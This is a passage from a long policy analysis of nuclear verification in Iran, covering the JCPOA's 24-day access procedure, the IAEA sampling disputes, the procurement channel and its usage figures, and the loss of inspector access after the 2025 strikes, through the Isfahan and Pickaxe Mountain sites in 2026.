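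Acton thought a delay of 24 days would make no material difference, because uranium can remain detectable for years. His main example was the Kalaye workshop, which Iran had about six months to clean in 2003. Samples taken there still contained enriched uranium. Syria tried to clean up Al Kibar after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, but the IAEA still found nuclear material. In both cases, the results helped persuade the agency's Board to formally find the country non-compliant. As late as 2025, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, the IAEA reported a significant number of processed uranium particles at one of three locations it had sampled in its Syrian investigation.

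Heinonen agreed about large plants, telling Congress that nobody could erase one in three weeks without leaving traces. But he expected Iran to cheat on a small scale, for example by making the uranium parts of a weapon. He told reporters that Iran could move the equipment out overnight, then use the 24 days to put in new floors and tiles, paint the ceiling and remove the ventilation, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader* reported. According to a critics' fact sheet published in the Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*, all the parts of a bomb could be put together in a building of 239 square yards (about 200 square meters).

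The samples disprove the same fact sheet's claim that Iran had "completely scrubbed" Kalaye in two weeks. Kalaye is an awkward case for Heinonen's argument about small rooms, because the workshop failed the test after months of cleaning even though Iran had used very little uranium there. A small room makes it easier to remove machines but not much easier to remove particles.

Heinonen's argument was stronger for work that involves no nuclear material. He testified that some of what Iran concealed in 2003 had left nothing for environmental samples to detect. At Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, where outsiders suspected research on centrifuges and weapons, Iran bulldozed the site, planted a garden and built a playground before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors found no trace of nuclear activity.

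That result did not clear the site. The IAEA later asked Iran about a disc of natural uranium metal, with signs of drilling, that might have been at Lavisan-Shian in 2002 or 2003. If the disc was there, demolition can prevent sampling from detecting uranium that was once present. But the demolition took Iran much longer than 24 days, and satellite images can show bulldozers at work.

The disc also weakens one reply to Heinonen. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in Truthout's *Ex-IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal* that by the time Iran was making weapon parts, only a few days would remain and access would be pointless. That is true of the final production of a bomb, but a state can practice on natural uranium years earlier, and catching that practice would give a long warning.

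The two men were mostly right about different violations. A delay of 24 days would barely help Iran hide a plant that enriches uranium or converts it to gas, but it could easily be enough to hide explosives tests or the mechanical testing of a new centrifuge. Shaping uranium parts would be easier to hide than a plant but harder than those tests, and on that violation the evidence favors Acton. For some violations, no realistic notice period would be short enough. Iran could delete a computer model of a bomb within the 24 hours' notice that the Additional Protocol allows.

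*Inspections and Monitoring* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the easiest violations to detect are also the most important, because producing the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. The agency could also wait to act until a secret plant was too far along to conceal but not yet running. Intelligence services would then watch the site throughout the dispute.

The critics' fact sheet had a better argument than its claim about Kalaye. Governments would need to know what Iran had done before they gave up the deal over it, and a few particles might not be enough to establish that. In an early example, samples taken in 2015 at Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected past weapons work, contained particles of processed uranium that Iran still had not explained four years later, according to FDD. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) objected that Iran had been allowed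 to carry out the inspection itself. It matters who takes the samples and where they may take them, because each sample shows only what was on that exact spot.

### What happened when inspectors asked

Inspectors often used complementary access in Iran. They made 33 such visits there in 2019, out of 149 worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*. In 2020 they made about 32, a fifth of the world total of 161, according to Bloomberg figures cited in the Iranian news agency YJC's *Bloomberg claims nuclear watchdog carried out three inspections a month last year*. Iran thus accepted short-notice visits as routine. But many such visits are to places the agency already knows, such as uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so these figures are weak evidence of what Iran would do if inspectors asked to visit a place it wanted to hide.

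The Turquzabad warehouse in Tehran is better evidence. Israel told the IAEA about it in the summer of 2018, while shipping containers were still there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz Abad*. By the time Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed the site publicly that September, the containers were leaving or gone. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, stressed that the agency had to review outside information rigorously, and it did not ask Iran about the site until early 2019. The institute judged that "an important opportunity was lost".

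Satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at the warehouse from early November 2018, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Inspectors took samples on 22 February 2019, five months after Netanyahu's speech. They found processed natural uranium, and further analysis found particles of low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The agency judged Iran's explanation of the natural uranium "not technically credible".

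Turquzabad supports both sides of the 2015 argument. The uranium survived the scraping, as Acton would have predicted. But the containers were gone, and in 2021 the agency could say only that nuclear material, or equipment contaminated by it, had been there. In 2025 it still assessed only that Iran had kept nuclear material or related equipment at the warehouse from 2009 to 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). A visit in the summer of 2018 might have settled whether it was material or equipment. Section Q could not have shortened this delay, because its time limit starts only when the agency asks for access.

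In 2020 Iran refused access to two other sites, Varamin and a place the agency calls "Marivan". The agency suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore at Varamin in 2003 and had possibly tested explosives outdoors at "Marivan" the same year. It sent Iran questions in the summer of 2019 and got no answer. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), the agency gave notice on 26 and 27 January 2020 of visits on 28 and 30 January, and Iran refused both. Iran wrote that it would not recognize "any allegation on past activities". It cited the JCPOA and the December 2015 Board resolution that closed the earlier investigation of Iran's weapons work.

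In June the Board called on Iran to provide prompt access. In late August Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, went to Tehran and reached an agreement. Inspectors sampled both sites in August and September and found processed uranium at each, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004 and part of "Marivan" had shown signs of a cleanup since July 2019. The agency sent Iran the results in January 2021, almost a year after it had first asked to visit.

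### Was the 24-day procedure ever used?

These IAEA reports do not record any use of Section Q. The agency described its visits to all three sites as complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and in January 2020 it told Iran that its requests were "not related to" its monitoring of the JCPOA. The agency could have made an unpublicized Section Q request elsewhere, but the longest known dispute over access during the deal was handled without the deal's own procedure for such disputes.

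On paper, Section Q fitted the case, since the agency was concerned about undeclared material at undeclared places. The 24 days would have run out around 20 February 2020, six months before Iran opened the sites. The agency did not explain in those reports why it did not use Section Q, but two reasons seem likely. First, Iran was using the JCPOA as its excuse for not answering, so the agency had good reason to rely on obligations that did not come from the deal. Second, if Iran had still refused access on day 25, the remaining parties would have had to choose between doing nothing and starting a process that could end the deal. Iran had by then already lost much of the deal's benefit because the United States had reimposed sanctions.

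Without the deadline, inspectors got in only after seven months of letters, a Board resolution and a visit by the director general. During that time other governments could treat Iran's refusal as a bad sign, but it was ambiguous, because a state with something to hide would refuse and so might a state that objected to reopening a closed file, which was the reason Iran gave.

The samples from Varamin strongly support Acton's claim that uranium lingers, because the suspected work was about 17 years old. That long delay also makes them poor evidence that inspectors would reach a secret plant in time to stop it. When inspectors made these visits, Iran was not suspected of enriching uranium at any of the sites.

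The case still took years after inspectors found the particles. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors went on to lose much more of their access. By May 2023 Iran had offered a possible explanation for the particles at "Marivan", and the agency had no further questions about them, but its questions about Varamin and Turquzabad remained open. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites it was investigating had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran replied that sabotage had contaminated the sites. The IAEA's Board declared Iran in non-compliance that June, more than six years after inspectors took the first samples at Turquzabad.

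## How was a secret program to be caught through its supplies?

Inspectors can't use their right to visit a suspect site until they know it exists. Acton expected monitoring Iran's supplies to help, because to cheat, Iran would have to hide a whole supply chain as well as a plant.

Richard Nephew, in *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program*, traced this supply chain step by step for the Arms Control Association in 2015. He wrote that a secret program needs nuclear material, equipment to make it weapons-grade, and time. It could use knowledge from the declared program but little else, because any contact with a monitored site might expose it. Nephew had been on the American negotiating team, and his conclusion that the deal made successful cheating "a virtually impossible task" goes further than his evidence supports. But his list of what Iran would have to hide is still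 the clearest statement of the argument.

### From the mine to the enrichment hall

The deal put different controls on each part of the chain, and they were to last for different periods:

| What a secret program needs | Control under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | Monitoring of production, stocks and delivery | 25 years |
| A conversion plant | Duty to report any new plant once Iran decides to build it | As long as Iran's safeguards agreement |
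| New centrifuges | Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Existing centrifuges | Continuous monitoring of those in storage | 15 years |
| An enrichment hall | Ban on enrichment anywhere but Natanz | 15 years |
| Foreign equipment | Approval of imports | 10 years |

A secret program would first need natural uranium, about 8,000 kg for one bomb by the figures used earlier. If the ore contained one part of uranium in a thousand, workers would have to mine and process at least 8,000 metric tons of it. A mill then concentrates the ore into yellowcake. Iran's basic safeguards agreement requires a complete inventory only of material pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, as *Inspections and Monitoring* explains, so monitoring yellowcake closed a gap.

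Annex I of the deal, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), let the IAEA verify that all of Iran's yellowcake, whether produced or bought, went to the conversion plant at Esfahan or a later plant of the same kind. Iran also had to give the agency enough information to check how much yellowcake Iran produced and held. Inspectors could then compare what left the mill with what reached Esfahan, and a shortfall would mean some yellowcake had gone elsewhere.

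Centrifuges cannot use yellowcake, so Iran would also need a secret plant to convert it into UF6, and then it would need centrifuges. The easiest source was the surplus Iran had put into storage, but the IAEA was monitoring that stockpile continuously, and Nephew expected the agency to notice a theft well before Iran could finish a secret enrichment plant.

The alternative was to make new centrifuges. To guard against this, the negotiators concentrated on two components: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a thin flexible joint between sections of a rotor. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so a reliable count of rotor tubes limits the number of centrifuges that could exist. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of every rotor tube and bellows in the country, including those inside working centrifuges, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the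 equipment that makes them: flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind tubes from carbon fiber; and mandrels, the forms around which both kinds of tube are made. The IAEA could monitor all this equipment to verify that Iran used it only for permitted centrifuges.

Making plutonium instead would have posed the same problem. Iran would have needed a secret reactor, foreign parts for it, and a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. It had no experience of building such a plant, and Nephew thought learning how could take the full 15 years of the deal's limits on the technology. Israel had also found Syria's secret reactor, which North Korea helped to build, before it was running.

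Watching several steps is more likely to expose a secret program than watching one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has to hide four activities and that each has a 30% chance of being noticed in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one activity is noticed is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In reality they would not be independent, since a government that hides a mine well probably hides a workshop well too, so the benefit of watching several steps would be smaller. If the state already had a hidden stockpile of uncounted centrifuges and yellowcake, it would have only two activities left to hide, and the 76% would fall to 51%.

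### How the procurement channel worked

Iran could not make everything itself, so the negotiators wanted to know what it bought. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council (2015) made the import rules binding on every UN member, including countries outside the deal. Governments needed approval to supply Iran with goods on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. One list covers goods designed specially for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial or military uses. A government also needed approval to supply unlisted goods if it thought they could help Iran break the deal. Training, financing and brokering related to any of these goods also needed approval, as did Iranian purchases of stakes in foreign uranium mines.

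The exporting country applied, not Iran. According to the EEAS's *Annex IV* and the more detailed arrangements in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), an application went through these steps:

1. The exporting government sent a proposal to the Security Council. It had to describe the goods, name the seller and the buyer, state where and for what Iran would use them, and attach a certificate of that use signed by an Iranian authority.
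2. An EU coordinator forwarded the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six powers. The IAEA received a copy if the goods were for Iran's nuclear program.
3. Each member of the group had 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any of them could ask for ten more. If nobody had objected after 30 working days, the group recommended approval.
4. A single objection was enough for a negative recommendation unless two members sent the case to the Joint Commission within five working days. The Commission then had ten working days to decide, by consensus.
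5. The recommendation went to the Security Council, where it took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it, under procedures that the UN Security Council (2016) published as the deal took effect.

In practice any one of the six powers could block a sale, because the Joint Commission could not overrule a power without that power's consent. This veto worked against Iran in a dispute, as did the majority rule for visits to suspect sites. The United States gave up its place in the working group when it left the deal in 2018. It could still ask the Security Council to vote to reject a sale, but Russia or China could veto the rejection.

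Supervision continued after an import was approved. Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where it meant to use imported goods from the specialized nuclear list. For dual-use goods, the exporting country was responsible for the checks and had to obtain the right to verify where the goods were and how Iran was using them. The two countries had to agree on how to do this, and the Joint Commission could lend experts if asked. This was a heavy burden for a small exporting country with no nuclear specialists of its own, and a government that wanted the sale had little reason to check carefully.

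Some trade needed only a notification, according to a briefing from the UN Security Council. The briefing listed Iran's exports of surplus enriched uranium, the agreed conversions of the Arak reactor and the Fordow plant, and equipment for light-water reactors such as the one at Bushehr.

### Why a purchase outside the channel mattered

Proving that a suspicious import is meant for a bomb is usually difficult. If an intelligence service learns that Iran has bought carbon fiber, Iran can say the fiber is for aircraft or pressure tanks, and outsiders would need to trace the shipment to a workshop to refute it. The procurement channel made a violation much easier to prove, because such an import was a violation if nobody had approved the sale, regardless of what Iran wanted it for.

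Nephew thought this would especially help analysts, because lawful purchases would be on record and analysts could rule them out as explanations. The intelligence services of the United States and its allies already spent heavily on watching Iranian imports, and Acton expected these countries to pass evidence of an undeclared purchase to the IAEA. Its inspectors could then investigate on the ground, and evidence such as an invoice could lead them to a building that satellites had not identified.

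The rule was clearest for goods on the specialized nuclear list. For dual-use goods, the wording left Iran some room to argue. Annex IV sent these goods to the working group if they were for Iran's permitted nuclear program or for "non-nuclear civilian" use, but it did not mention military uses such as missiles. The Joint Commission's application form covered all listed dual-use goods without that condition, but it let applicants choose only between the same two uses. A company selling a flow-forming machine to Iran's missile program therefore had no suitable way to apply. Iran could claim that such a purchase fell outside the channel, and its critics could answer that the Security Council had not approved any such sale. The two sides would then be arguing about purpose again, which the channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

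Failed purchases raised a similar difficulty. Annex IV barred Iran from carrying out a transfer without approval, but it barred Iran from *seeking* listed goods only for nuclear activities inconsistent with the deal. On a literal reading, if customs officers stopped a shipment before it left port, other governments would still have to show what Iran had wanted it for.

Even when a violation was clear, governments still had to decide how to respond. Gambill expected them to overlook small offenses, and one unapproved crate of valves would be a small offense. Finding the crate was useful mostly because it could start an investigation.

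### How much did anyone use it?

The channel handled very little trade:

| Total since January 2016, as of | Proposals | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| December 2023 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The procurement channel was little used at first. A report from late 2016 recorded that the working group had reviewed five proposals from two countries in the previous six months (UN Security Council, 2016). Presenting the totals for July 2017, the Facilitator, the Council member in charge of the resolution, spoke of "growing confidence" in the channel (UN Security Council, 2017). But 15 of the first 18 proposals had come from a single regional group of countries. Use then increased, and a report the following summer recorded 13 proposals from three countries in six months (UN Security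 Council, 2018).

The growth did not last. *Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) reported no new proposals in the second half of that year. *Letter dated 14 December 2023 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023) reported only eight more over the next four years. Five countries in all had applied since the deal took effect.

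Delay may have discouraged some sellers. Applications took an average of 46 calendar days in the first 18 months and 50 over the longer period. Fifty calendar days is about 36 working days, so the working group's members seem to have used most of the time they had. Still, seven weeks is a tolerable wait for industrial machinery, and the group turned down only five of the 42 proposals it decided by the end of 2023.

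The return of American sanctions in 2018 is a more likely cause of the later decline, because companies that feared losing business in the United States had good reason to avoid Iran. Some lawful trade also never appeared in these totals. In the second half of 2022, for example, the United Nations (2022) recorded no new proposals but eight notifications of permitted nuclear activities. Iranian buyers may also have illegally bypassed the channel. The totals cannot show whether they did, because they would not include illegal purchases, and the UN kept the details of the applications confidential.

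Only 37 sales were approved in eight years. This low use helped detection, because an analyst who found a listed item on its way to Iran had very few lawful explanations to rule out. But it also left little evidence of whether the end-use checks worked.

The lists of controlled goods also became outdated. In November 2019 the Facilitator proposed adopting the newest versions, which the IAEA had just published, but a Council member put the proposal on hold. Four years later the Facilitator's report still cited the older versions. A government could choose to submit a newer item that was not yet listed, but an import that no list covered was no longer automatically a violation.

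### What could get past the controls

A purchase outside the channel counts as evidence only if somebody discovers it. Nephew replied that nobody should assume Iran would succeed at evasion. The UN banned uranium sales to Iran in 2006, and over the next nine years there were no verified deliveries except fuel for Bushehr. That record is encouraging for uranium, which a cheat would need by the ton, but it is weaker evidence about machine parts and materials, which are smaller and have many innocent buyers. Iran installed most of its nearly 20,000 centrifuges after the UN sanctions began, so the sanctions did not stop the program from growing. Nephew cited reports of material shortages in the program, which suggest that the restrictions at least slowed it.

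Iran could also avoid imports by making centrifuge parts at home. The monitoring of rotors and bellows was meant to cover this, but it depended on Iran declaring the right equipment. *Inspections and Monitoring* points out that Iran's missile program used many of the same machines and materials: flow-forming and filament-winding machines, high-strength aluminum, carbon fiber, and maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Iran did not have to declare equipment or material used for non-nuclear purposes. It could therefore have moved a machine from a missile factory to a secret centrifuge workshop without using anything the IAEA monitored or buying anything abroad.

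This seems to me the most serious weakness, because Iran did not have to evade the rules until the day it diverted the machine.

 The diversion would still leave Iran in need of yellowcake and a conversion plant, so it removed one obstacle and not the whole chain.

Hidden stocks from before the deal were a harder problem. The initial inventory of rotors did not remove Heinonen's worry about undeclared centrifuges, because inspectors could count only what Iran showed them. Nephew thought a complete secret program was unlikely because Iran had so much trouble supplying its declared one. He also argued that nobody can disprove such a suspicion, and that the United States was wrong in 2003 to treat Iraq's lack of cooperation as proof of hidden weapons.

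The comparison with Iraq is a good reason not to go to war over a suspicion, but it does not show that the inventory is complete. The deal protected against old stocks indirectly. Hidden centrifuges would still need uranium and a place to run, and a few hundred kilograms of hidden yellowcake would be far too little for a bomb.

Finally, Iran might have skipped the chain by buying weapons-grade material, or a finished bomb, from North Korea. Nephew answered that intelligence services watched both countries closely and that American and allied navies could board a suspicious ship. Air transport would be harder to stop, though he noted that the route would cross China, which had no interest in allowing it. He conceded that no realistic deal with Iran could rule out such a purchase.

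Nephew compared the supply controls with the situation before the negotiations, when Iran did not have to tell the IAEA about its yellowcake production and did not let the agency count centrifuge parts. Compared with that, the controls were a large improvement, because a secret program would have to be bigger, slower and more dependent on luck.

### What happened to the channel in 2025

The procurement channel was due to close first, when Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. At that point, the monitoring of rotors would still have about a decade to run, and the monitoring of yellowcake about 15 years. After that date, Iran could have imported a filament-winding machine without UN approval, and inspectors would have had to rely on Iran to declare it.

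By that time the other controls had mostly lapsed, because Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021. The channel still formally existed, and in the spring of 2025 the Joint Commission was still filing its regular report on the working group. The Security Council had no Facilitator to receive the report, so the Council's president had to pass it on, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

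On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions ended on 27 September without a resolution to keep them lifted. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records the three European governments' view that six earlier resolutions are back in force, including the one from 2006 that banned uranium sales. It also records the view of China, Russia and Iran that the Europeans had no right to start the procedure, that its result is void, and that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on 18 October.

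The Facilitator's mandate ended on that day too. In its last months the channel had received six notifications and no proposals.

Both interpretations leave Iran without a procurement channel, but they differ on whether UN rules restrict its suppliers. In the view of Britain, France and Germany, the old UN bans apply again, so any company that sold Iran centrifuge materials, including a Chinese or Russian one, would be violating them. In the view of China and Russia, no Security Council resolution restricts such a sale. China, Russia and Iran repeated their position in another joint letter on 1 December 2025.

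## What has Iran's record since 2018 shown?

All the parties took part in the JCPOA for two years and four months, from January 2016 until President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, so the full rules were tested for only about three and a half of the 10 to 25 years they were meant to last.

### Breaches in the open

American sanctions returned in August and November 2018. Exactly a year after the American withdrawal, Iran announced it would reduce its commitments in steps, 60 days apart, unless the remaining parties made up for its lost trade. On 1 July 2019 its enriched uranium stock passed the 300 kg cap, and the IAEA confirmed this the same day. A week later Iran enriched uranium above the 3.67% limit. It dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In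 January 2020 it announced it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges.

These breaches do not fit the 2015 categories well. Iran was exceeding limits at declared plants, which is how a breakout would begin, but it announced each step, let inspectors measure the result and offered to reverse it if sanctions eased. Gambill's creepout comes closest, since no single step seemed worth a war. But he had expected Iran to excuse or disguise its excesses to keep the benefits of the deal. With most of those benefits gone, Iran publicized its breaches to pressure the Europeans. Detection was almost immediate but made little difference, because the other governments had no agreed response.

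The later steps were much larger. In January 2021, weeks after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran began enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow. That April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%. Reaching 19.75% takes about nine tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb, according to the first section's table, and a common published estimate for reaching 60% is about 99%. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

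Iran's breakout time had fallen from a year to less than Heinonen had allowed for the IAEA to notice an undisguised breakout and for its Board to respond. Yet Iran did not attempt a breakout. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Breakout time was a measure of Iran's capability and a poor guide to its decisions.

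In January 2023, IAEA inspectors at Fordow, one of Iran's declared plants, noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA found no build-up of uranium at that level. The episode supports Acton's expectation that the IAEA would quickly detect misuse of a declared plant.

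### How inspectors lost count of the centrifuges

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. The IAEA negotiated a stopgap under which cameras in the centrifuge workshops would keep recording, and Iran would store the recordings and hand them over if sanctions ended. The sanctions did not end, and the agency never got the recordings. In June 2022, after the Board criticized Iran over the old undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

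Inspectors depend on what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are. If they go a year without monitoring the machines that make rotor tubes, they can afterward count only the rotors Iran shows them. They cannot tell whether the workshop made few rotors that year or made many and sent some elsewhere. Production logs can reduce this uncertainty, but they are written by the state that inspectors are checking.

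The workshop at Karaj shows how easily a record can be broken. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that a drone attack hit it in June 2021, as part of an Israeli campaign against centrifuge production. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and inspectors did not find its recording in the remains. By January 2022 Iran had moved the work to an unspecified location at Isfahan. The sabotage delayed Iran's program, but it also helped destroy the record that other governments would need to find any missing centrifuges.

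The IAEA later told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and yellowcake, and could not restore it. The deal had supplied the baseline Heinonen wanted, but that baseline lasted only about five years. In November 2025, Albright and colleagues still listed as an open question how many centrifuges Iran had built before that year's war but never installed.

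Iran's basic safeguards agreement still applied, so inspectors kept measuring the enriched uranium at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and they could count the centrifuges installed at the enrichment plants. Until June 2025 they had a good account of Iran's enriched uranium but a poor one of its centrifuges overall.

### The strikes of June 2025

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined in on 22 June, dropping 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and firing cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

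They also ended the IAEA's count of Iran's uranium. The agency estimates that just before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. According to Kiprinform, that is enough for 10 nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. No inspector has checked the stock since. The figure is an estimate for June 2025, though news reports often present it as what Iran has now. Some of the material may be damaged or under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it.

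The agency has become less certain about where the stock went. In November 2025 it still assessed that the material had not left the three sites, though Iran could have moved it within them. In a February 2026 report, it confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the Isfahan tunnels, according to ThePrint. In March its director general, Rafael Grossi, said he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there. By 18 November he said the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

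Iran and the IAEA came close to restoring access once. On 9 September 2025 they agreed in Cairo on a process for inspecting the bombed sites. The European governments that had triggered the return of UN sanctions considered them back in force at the end of that month, and Iran, which had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, called it void. After the IAEA Board passed a resolution critical of Iran in November, Iran formally notified the agency that it considered the agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

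### Was there a new nuclear agreement in 2026?

The United States and Iran had no nuclear agreement in force at the start of December 2026. They held talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February that year, and Grossi attended to advise on verification, according to Newsday. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum of understanding in June. American officials read the draft to journalists, and the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium. Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. CSIS quotes a clause under which Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" in the meantime. Compliance would have been hard to verify, because nobody outside Iran knew what the status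 quo was.

The memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran had closed, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Sources disagree on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended it. The Associated Press (2026) described the war as continuing in September, when the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran attacked American targets in Jordan. The two sides were still exchanging fire in November.

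Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran that autumn to propose direct talks, and Iran's foreign minister replied publicly that he saw no need for a meeting yet. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We're not looking really for an agreement", according to the National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. Qatar said the same day that its mediation was continuing.

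### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not seen it. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has also not provided the plant's design information.

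The best guess is that the plant is inside the tunnel complex under a mountain at Isfahan. Diplomats told Reuters they believed this, and Albright and colleagues reached the same judgment, although a senior diplomat said the plant's whereabouts were unknown. In the autumn of 2025 Iran rebuilt the northern of the tunnels' three entrances and put up two thick barriers that would stop a missile from flying straight in. Albright and colleagues inferred that the tunnels probably held something of very high value, "possibly the new centrifuge plant or the HEU [highly enriched uranium] stockpile or both". The barriers are good evidence that Iran wants to protect the tunnels, but they are not evidence of what is inside.

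In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance and asked for access to the uranium as soon as possible "in light of this activity". The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears Iran is moving part of its stock toward the new plant. The agency had described similar traffic in February, and the vehicles could equally be bringing in building materials.

The case resembles Fordow. Albright and his colleagues write that Iran was building this plant secretly and announced it only at the last moment. Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the early-notice rule at issue over Fordow, in February 2021. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend the rule on its own. If the plant had not yet received any uranium, Iran could again say it had met the older 180-day deadline.

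A declaration is supposed to give inspectors a location, but this one named a plant without giving a usable one. The plant therefore counts as declared but is as protected as a secret site. Section Q's 24-day procedure would not have helped, because it covered undeclared locations. Iran was already required to give the agency access to a declared plant, but it had no deadline for doing so.

### Pickaxe Mountain

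A tunnel complex known as Pickaxe Mountain lies about two kilometers south of Natanz. In 2020, Iran announced that it would build an underground centrifuge workshop there to replace one at Natanz that an explosion had wrecked. The IAEA has asked for information and access. According to Norman, Peled and Ward (2026), in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, it has received only a 2021 statement that Iran intended to carry out nuclear activities at the site. Norman, Peled and Ward also reported that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in the fall of 2025.

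CSIS tested that claim as far as satellites allow. Its analysts compared six years of radar images, in which roads and buildings look bright and undisturbed desert looks dark, and checked the changes against optical photographs. They found heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then the most road activity in the site's history. High-resolution images from July and August 2026 showed new concrete around the entrances, paved roads and the removal of excavated rock. The analysts concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging to building inside.

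The study could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. It concluded that the site probably could not enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuous, security had not been stepped up and the only vehicles seen were construction vehicles. That is reasonable evidence against a working plant, but weak evidence against crates of stored centrifuges, which need no power and little traffic. Images of the roads are compatible with all three explanations the study considered for the site: the centrifuge assembly hall that Iran announced, an enrichment plant to raise the 60% stock to weapons grade, and a place for weapons-related work that the strikes had destroyed elsewhere.

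Even the depth is uncertain, because estimates of 80 to 100 meters are based on the volume of rock Iran has removed, and a tunnel produces about the same volume whether it runs downward or sideways. Analysts also disagree about how fast the work was going. CSIS had reported a faster pace in the months after the June 2025 strikes, while Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw no expansion or acceleration as of that September.

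Grossi's statement in September 2026 was just as limited. "There are some indications that there is movement around this construction site," he said, according to Ynet, and he added that the agency had no concrete information about what was happening there. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said a year earlier that satellite images could not settle the question and that inspectors should, but his government has not let them in.

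In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to another mountain site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe and Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that building work had been visible there since December 2025. An analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a new missile base, but said it was too early to tell. Analysts now photograph Iran's tunnels constantly but still cannot tell which ones matter, a difficulty Eisenstadt foresaw in 2015.

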